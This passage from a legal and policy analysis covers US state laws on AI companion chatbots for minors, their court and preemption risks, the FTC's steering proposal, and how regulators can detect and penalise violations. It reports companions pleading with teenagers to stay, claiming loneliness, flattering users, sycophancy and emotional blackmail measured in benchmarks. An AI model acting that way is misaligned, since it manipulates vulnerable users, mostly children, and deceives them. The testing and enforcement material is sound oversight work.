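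The definition of a companion can also expose a statute to a free-speech challenge. According to the Ninth Circuit, trial judges in several states have found social media laws content-based because they single out sites for social interaction. An operator could argue that Oregon's definition is also content-based because it depends partly on whether a chatbot asks about emotional topics. New York's broad definition is less open to that argument.

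### Lawsuits against the chatbot laws

By early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have sued over any of the five companion laws. The closest case is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) reports that the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI waited almost three months after the law passed and sued only days before it took effect. xAI has appealed.

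The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates the First Amendment. It suggests that companies planning to block the Washington and Oregon laws before January 1, 2027 are late to act, since the governors signed them in the spring. A company challenging New York's law can better justify its delay, because the governor signed it only at the end of October.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

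Congress can override state laws, either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with them. In *Lorillard*, Massachusetts lost its outdoor advertising rules for cigarettes without any ruling on free speech, because a federal law expressly reserved the regulation of cigarette advertising and health to Congress. A federal chatbot law with a similar clause could override all five state laws. Attempts to pass a law overriding state AI rules had failed when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

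President Trump has tried to reach the same result through the courts. In December 2025, his Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The department's memo creating the task force lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as a possible ground for these challenges.

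The order can't override a state law by itself, because a president can direct federal lawyers but can't make federal law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. It also asks officials to draft a federal AI law that would leave state child-safety laws in place. That exemption applies only to the draft, so it doesn't bind the task force, but the administration would find it politically awkward to attack a law against companions that plead with children. Attacking a law that also restricts adults would be less awkward.

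In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law makes companies take race, sex and religion into account. Laws on AI companions do not do this, so the Colorado case is a poor model for challenging them.

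Older federal laws could also block the statute. NetChoice argued that California's design code conflicted with the federal children's privacy law and with Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. It also argued that the code violated the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The trial judge found all three arguments unlikely to succeed, partly because the two sides had barely developed them. Section 230 should be even harder for a companion's operator to use, because the operator's own software generates the replies.

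### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering

The executive order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until the end of the month. According to the agency, its two commissioners approved the proposed statement unanimously.

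Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask. Consumers therefore expect truthful and accurate answers, within the technology's limits. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim may be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes are not deceptive, though misleading claims about how often they happen might be.

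Under the FTC's proposed policy, complying with a state law does not excuse secret steering of an AI product. The FTC also argues that Section 5 overrides any state law that "requires an AI firm to deceive its consumers", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. Its main example is Colorado's law. Disclosing the aim of the steering avoids a deception charge only if the notice is prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

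Critics attack both the theory of deception and the claim about state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in a joint comment that a language model has no neutral, unaltered state for a company to depart from, since training always involves choices about what counts as a good answer. The groups also call the proposal viewpoint discrimination, because its examples of distortion include efforts to promote "equity" and correct "historical injustices". They compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to disclose their editorial slant.

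According to Techdirt, the FTC declined in 2004 to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the content of the news. In a comment accepting part of the proposal, Sayyed (2026) agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5.

The critics have the better argument on preemption. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that had written to the FTC before the proposal appeared, points out that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that state consumer-protection laws are valid unless they are incompatible with it. Few state laws force a company to deceive people, because it can usually comply and tell its users that it is doing so. A policy statement also lacks the force of law, so a court would have to find the conflict in Section 5 itself.

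The FTC's theory would fit a companion law poorly. Banning a chatbot from saying "I'll be lonely" removes a claim that is probably false, and banning flattery should make its judgements more accurate. New York's memory clause is more vulnerable to the theory, because a chatbot that must ignore a peanut allergy a child mentioned in an earlier conversation gives a worse answer than the child expects. The operator could still comply openly by telling users that the chatbot does not use earlier conversations.

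The theory could even be used against an operator that secretly trains its companion to prolong conversations. But the proposal is mainly about ideology and factual accuracy, and the FTC has given no sign that it plans to use the theory this way.

States should also be careful about which criticisms they adopt. The joint commenters argue that the FTC may police an AI company's billing and marketing claims but not the substance of what its system says. If courts accepted that argument and applied it to the states, it would protect a companion's flattery as well as its political statements.

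In August, DiResta still described the statement as proposed, and as of early December 2026 the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### The clauses from safest to most exposed

This ranking assumes that the clause protects minors and that a court treats a companion's words as speech.

| Rank | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No false claims in a companion's sales pitch | Misleading commercial speech has no protection. |
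| 2 | A notice that the companion is an AI | It is factual and short. Frequent reminders are riskier. |
| 3 | No sales by the companion | *Central Hudson* applies, and the operator can still sell on a separate screen. |
| 4 | No training reward for keeping users after a goodbye | It forbids no particular sentence, but courts have not decided whether training is expression. |
| 5 | No claims of loneliness at a goodbye | It depends on content, but it is precise and targets a statement that is probably false. |
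| 6 | A daily time limit | It ignores content but blocks every kind of conversation, and Virginia apparently lost a similar case. |
| 7 | No flattery | It depends on content, praise is usually an opinion that nobody can prove false, and the line is hard to draw. |
| 8 | No manipulation that harms well-being | The Ninth Circuit has already kept similar wording on hold as too vague. |

The fifth and sixth clauses could easily swap places in the ranking. A judge who applied intermediate scrutiny to a time limit might uphold it, especially if it covered only the middle of the night, while strict scrutiny could defeat even a narrow ban on claims of loneliness. A ban on all claims of feeling, at any point in a conversation, would rank below both.

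Extending the clauses to adults would barely affect the defense of the first two. The third would need a new justification, and the fifth and seventh would probably fail unless adults could turn the forbidden messages back on.

A legislature that wants some of the riskier clauses should write each one so that it can take effect even if others are struck down. California passed its design code in 2022, and a trial judge later blocked all of it, partly because she thought the rest could not be separated from an invalid provision that gave businesses time to correct violations. In March 2026 the appeal court lifted that part of the order and sent the question back to her. By then, the dispute had delayed even provisions that NetChoice had never challenged individually.

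## Detecting violations and setting penalties

Even if a law on AI companions survives in court, officials have to catch the operators that break it. Every viewer of a commercial sees the same thing, but a companion writes a new reply each time a user says goodnight, and usually only that user reads it. To find out what the companion said, officials can test the app themselves, demand the operator's records, wait for complaints or rely on auditors.

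### Test accounts

An inspector can open an account as a fictional 15-year-old, chat for a while, say goodnight and save the reply. De Freitas and colleagues' audit worked much like this and needed no help from the operators. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, in which researchers bought Replika Pro accounts for several simulated people and set the companion up as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Software then played each person, first in ordinary conversation and then in prepared scenarios of up to 15 turns.

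Fifteen turns is still a short conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots declared romantic interest or claimed to be sentient much more often in longer conversations. The 19 users are not typical, but the pattern suggests that quick tests understate the problem. Most of Chen and Hiniker's participants shared excerpts from their chats. The study describes companions that begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges, which a tester with a new account might not encounter.

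Regulators could keep test accounts running for months, or ask users to donate their chats, as both of those studies did. Donated chats show what companions do in long relationships but not how often they do it, because people with bad experiences are more likely to volunteer.

The inspector also has to test the app itself. Researchers usually test chatbots through an API, the connection software developers use, because it is faster. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same accounts of personal conflicts to four chatbots through both the API and the ordinary website. Their measure of sycophancy includes softening deserved criticism and accepting a user's one-sided version of events.

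| Chatbot | Sycophantic replies through the API | Sycophantic replies on the website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek's difference is in the opposite direction, so an inspector can't just add a fixed amount to API results. Klem and Peters also sent each prompt to the websites three times. In about a quarter of the cases where a model judged the replies, the three replies did not all get the same verdict, so a single test can easily mislead.

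Test results also go out of date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, found that results for what was nominally the same model differed between test dates. A clean result in March is therefore weak evidence of how the same app behaves in June. Operators also block automated accounts for good security reasons, which makes large tests harder to run without their cooperation.

### Benchmarks for manipulation

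The best-known benchmark, or standard set of tests, for manipulative chatbots is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). *DarkBench* tested 14 models with 660 prompts and found dark patterns in 48% of replies on average. In the "user retention" category, the average was 77%, and individual models ranged from 41% to 97%.

Those numbers look alarming partly because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour. "User retention" here means trying to befriend the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, and the test doesn't measure whether users stay longer. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

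*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models against nine rules, starting from messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Grok-4.7 did best, breaking the rules in 13.8% of checks. Grok-3 had broken them in 67.3% of checks 19 months earlier. GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 28.6%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. Small companion developers can download models like DeepSeek and Qwen, so progress at the largest American companies may not reach their products.

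Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 32% of single exchanges and 39% of longer conversations. Part of that increase comes from the number of replies, since each one is another chance to break a rule.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary replies break a rule, because the researchers chose messages that had already made at least one older model misbehave. Their source also excludes conversations identified as coming from minors. They stress that a violation is behaviour linked to risk, not proven harm. A regulator could use the benchmark to compare models, but not to estimate how many teenagers receive a plea.

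*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of 13 models. GPT-4o played the human and also scored the conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 kinds of manipulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged totals above 30 out of 150. Emotional blackmail was rare, but it was the tactic most closely associated with the simulated user giving in. The user was a chatbot, so these results don't show how a teenager would respond.

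DeepSeek-V3.2's manipulation scores rose or fell sharply depending on its system prompt. A low score for a model therefore doesn't show that a companion app built on it is free of manipulation. The result also makes it harder for an operator to argue that it did everything reasonable if it never tried a simple instruction against manipulation.

A single score for warmth can reward flattery, so *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate the substance of a companion's support from its friendly tone, in Chinese and English.

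California's SB 1119 requires operators to assess a new companion's risks to children before release and cite the public benchmarks they consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. This precaution is sensible because a developer can train a model to pass a published test. Huang and colleagues keep their longer conversations secret for much the same reason.

### How many test conversations are enough

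Suppose a companion pleads with users in 5% of farewells. A single test then has a 95% chance of missing the plea. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95 raised to the number of tests. After 59 tests that chance falls just below 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of seeing at least one plea. Detecting rarer tactics takes many more tests.

| Share of farewells with the tactic | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
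|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Dividing three by the violation rate gives roughly the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. When tests find no violations, dividing three by the number of tests gives a rough upper limit on the true rate. De Freitas and colleagues saw no emotional pressure in 200 farewells to the wellness app Flourish, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

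The tests must be independent. Saying goodnight 59 times from one account is closer to a single test of one relationship, because the companion remembers the earlier goodnights. The rate may also vary between users. A companion that pleads in half of its farewells to the loneliest tenth of users, and never with anyone else, has an overall rate of 5%. An inspector who always poses as a cheerful teenager would never see the pleading, no matter how many accounts they opened.

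If the software that reads the replies wrongly flags 1% of them, 59 tests have a 45% chance of producing at least one false accusation. A person therefore has to read every flagged transcript before it goes into a complaint.

### Why one plea may not be enough

Washington's law, Oregon's law and SB 1119 require operators to take "reasonable measures" against the conduct they list. One plea in 59 tests proves that the companion can plead with users to stay, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 9%. The operator might have a good filter that lets through one plea in 2,000 farewells, or no filter at all.

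The regulator therefore needs to know more about the rate of pleas and what the operator did. Twenty pleas in 59 tests would be hard to attribute to chance. The regulator could also strengthen its case by showing that the operator had received warnings, never measured the problem or ignored a cheap remedy.

Confirming that an operator has fixed a problem takes more tests than finding it. If an operator says it has cut pleas to stay from 5% of farewells to 2%, an inspector needs about 590 tests before the change and 590 after it for an 80% chance of confirming that the rate fell at all. Running that many tests is manageable with software but not by hand.

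One transcript goes further in New York, whose ban has no reasonable-measures clause.

### What company records show

An operator's chat logs remove most of the sampling problem, because they can contain every farewell. But investigators can only ask for what the operator has kept. SB 1119, as posted on GovBuddy, requires operators to keep records of some conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years. It has no similar rule for ordinary farewells, so an operator could delete them every month. A legislature could require operators to keep a random sample with names removed. That would still reduce users' privacy somewhat, because an intimate conversation can identify someone even without a name.

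Logs also don't show whether a companion's pleas to stay keep teenagers in the conversation longer, because the companion may plead most with those who were already reluctant to leave.

An operator's internal experiments can show whether a companion's pleas to stay increase the time users spend with it, because software companies routinely give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. Such experiments are also evidence of what the company knew. If an operator learned that the pleas added eight minutes a night and kept using them, it could hardly claim that the effect was accidental.

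Most retention experiments measure minutes and return visits, not sleep or distress. A cautious company can also avoid creating evidence by not running experiments. SB 1119 requires operators to assess risks but not to test what keeps children talking. A statute could require that test for any companion that continues a conversation after a minor has said goodbye.

### Complaints and audits

Complaints are cheap to collect, and they reveal extreme cases that testers wouldn't think to look for. SB 1119 requires operators to accept incident reports from outsiders, and the state's attorney general must open a separate complaint channel by January 2028. New York's attorney general must also run a website for complaints.

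Complaints will probably miss quieter tactics such as the teaser. A teenager who loves a companion is unlikely to report it to the government, and the parents may never see the conversation.

California's audits are more ambitious, but the first are not due until January 1, 2029. An operator that lets children use its companion must have an independent auditor examine its compliance with SB 1119 by that date, or before the companion's first release if that is later. It must repeat the audit every two years, and before any substantial change that, by the operator's own assessment, will increase the risk to children.

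The audit is mainly a check of policies, controls and documents. The auditor has to describe the tests behind the operator's safeguards but does not have to test the companions directly. An operator with a well-documented filter that rarely works might therefore do well. The operator also hires and pays the auditor. Two of the statute's protections appear in only one of two versions of the audit section: a ban on making payment depend on the result, and a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. Which version applies depends on what happens to AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors.

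The public will see only a high-level summary of the report. The attorney general receives a longer summary from the operator and can demand the full report only for cause. The full report stays confidential, though the attorney general can use it in enforcement.

The largest gap is that operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year do not need an audit until 2032. Talkie and its Chinese version together brought in about $19.5 million in 2024. Linky brought in an estimated $700,000 in one month, which would be $8.4 million over a year. Unless the owners of these apps have much larger businesses elsewhere, California will audit the companies behind the largest general chatbots for three years before it audits the apps built for attachment. The exemption spares small companies a real cost, but the state could address the gap more cheaply by running its own test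 accounts on their apps.

### The size of the penalties

The FCC's 2024 order over the Hot Wheels commercials came to $3,334,000 for 113 stations, or about $29,500 per station, regardless of how many children had watched. California's SB 1119 instead allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. New York's statute allows up to $25,000 per violation but does not define a violation (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026).

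Suppose an operator's AI companions plead with 1,000 teenagers ten times each. The table compares the maximum penalties with Linky's estimated revenue of $8.4 million a year.

| Law and way of counting | Maximum penalty | Compared with annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, negligent | $5 million | 60% |
| California, intentional | $15 million | 1.8 times |
| New York, one violation for the feature | $25,000 | 0.3% |
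| New York, one violation per teenager | $25 million | 3 times |
| New York, one violation per plea | $250 million | 30 times |

New York's maximum penalty could be trivial for the company or put it out of business, depending on one undefined word. The law forbids providing unsafe features "to a covered user", which gives some support to counting one violation per teenager. Counting every plea would invite the objection that Brendan Carr raised in the Hot Wheels case, where he criticised the FCC for treating each airing of the commercial as a separate violation (Communications Daily, 2025). In the same dissent, quoted in TV Technology, Carr predicted an end to decisions that rest on "stacked penalties" and "creative math".

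California's unit is clearer, but the statute leaves open whether a teenager who ignored the plea is "affected". If the same 1,000 teenagers also received an offer to buy an outfit to save the relationship, the state could claim a second violation and double the total.

Whether these sums deter operators depends on the chance of getting caught. At $5,000 per child and a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, an operator should expect to lose $500 for each teenager its companion pleads with. Few teenagers bring in that much revenue. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $50, which a devoted user could bring in within a few months. Better detection may therefore deter more violations than a higher maximum penalty.

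For the largest companies, penalties can be compared with settlements they have already agreed to. Meta's settlement with the states over harm to young users is worth $18 billion, according to The Information's *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*. At $15,000 per affected child, California's penalties would reach that total at 1.2 million children.

New York can also make an operator give up its profits from a violation and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. Losing a model would hurt most operators far more than a $25,000 fine. To avoid destroying its model, an operator would argue that it obtained its users' chats lawfully, even if the companion's replies broke the law.

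### Enforcement so far

Most enforcement against companions and chatbots has relied on older laws, and very little of it has produced a ruling on manipulation.

Italy's €5 million fine on Luka, the company behind Replika, is the main example of a regulator penalising an AI companion operator. The Italian data protection authority found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age check. Both were breaches of privacy law, so the authority did not have to consider whether Replika manipulates anyone.

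In December 2025, a large group of American attorneys general wrote to the main chatbot companies about their chatbots' sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked for safeguards, including independent testing, and warned that such replies could break state law. The letter imposed no penalty, but companies that received it will find it harder to say later that they did not know about the problem.

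In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five lawsuits, including Megan Garcia's, over harm to young people. Google was a defendant partly because of its close ties to Character.AI. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to Google. The settlements spared the families a trial but left no verdict that other families could cite.

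In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately in state court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

The eight states rely on consumer-protection law, and part of their argument applies well to companions. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. The states also accuse the company of misleading people about safety. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, described ChatGPT as "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replies that it has built parental controls, break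 reminders and protections for younger users.

The gravest allegations concern suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. A court could find that OpenAI misled people about those dangers without deciding whether it may design a chatbot to hold their attention. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of Florida's suit or any of the eight other suits.

### Who should enforce the rules

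State attorneys general have the best combination of powers for a case about pleas. They can demand an operator's logs before they sue, they do not need a client who has suffered a serious injury, and they can ask a court to order changes in how the companion behaves. But if several states sue separately, their courts may reach different rulings, and a small state may struggle to pay for experts who can examine a language model.

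SB 1119 also lets certain local prosecutors sue. Each office keeps the penalties it wins (the attorney general's go into a state enforcement fund), which gives local prosecutors a reason to take cases but also to prefer lucrative ones. Under the public-enforcement clause, only the attorney general can get a court order to stop the conduct.

Private lawsuits give families compensation and can force a company to hand over internal documents, but they work badly for small injuries. Under SB 1119, a child can sue only for actual harm. Financial losses must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The 15-year-old in the goodnight example, who lost some sleep and was offered a cheap outfit, would probably have no claim without evidence of damage to health. New York's law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

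The FTC could cover the whole country with one order, and it has already collected records from seven companies through its study. But it has not brought a case over a companion's manipulation, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. At present it would be more useful as a source of evidence than as the main enforcer.

Enforcers cannot collect much from a company that has little money. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. At California's higher rate, penalties for 1,334 children would use up that entire sum. Bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer-protection suit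 and win an order against the company, but the state must then claim any money alongside the other creditors. For operators this financially weak, an early order to stop the pleas is more useful than a large fine after the company has failed.
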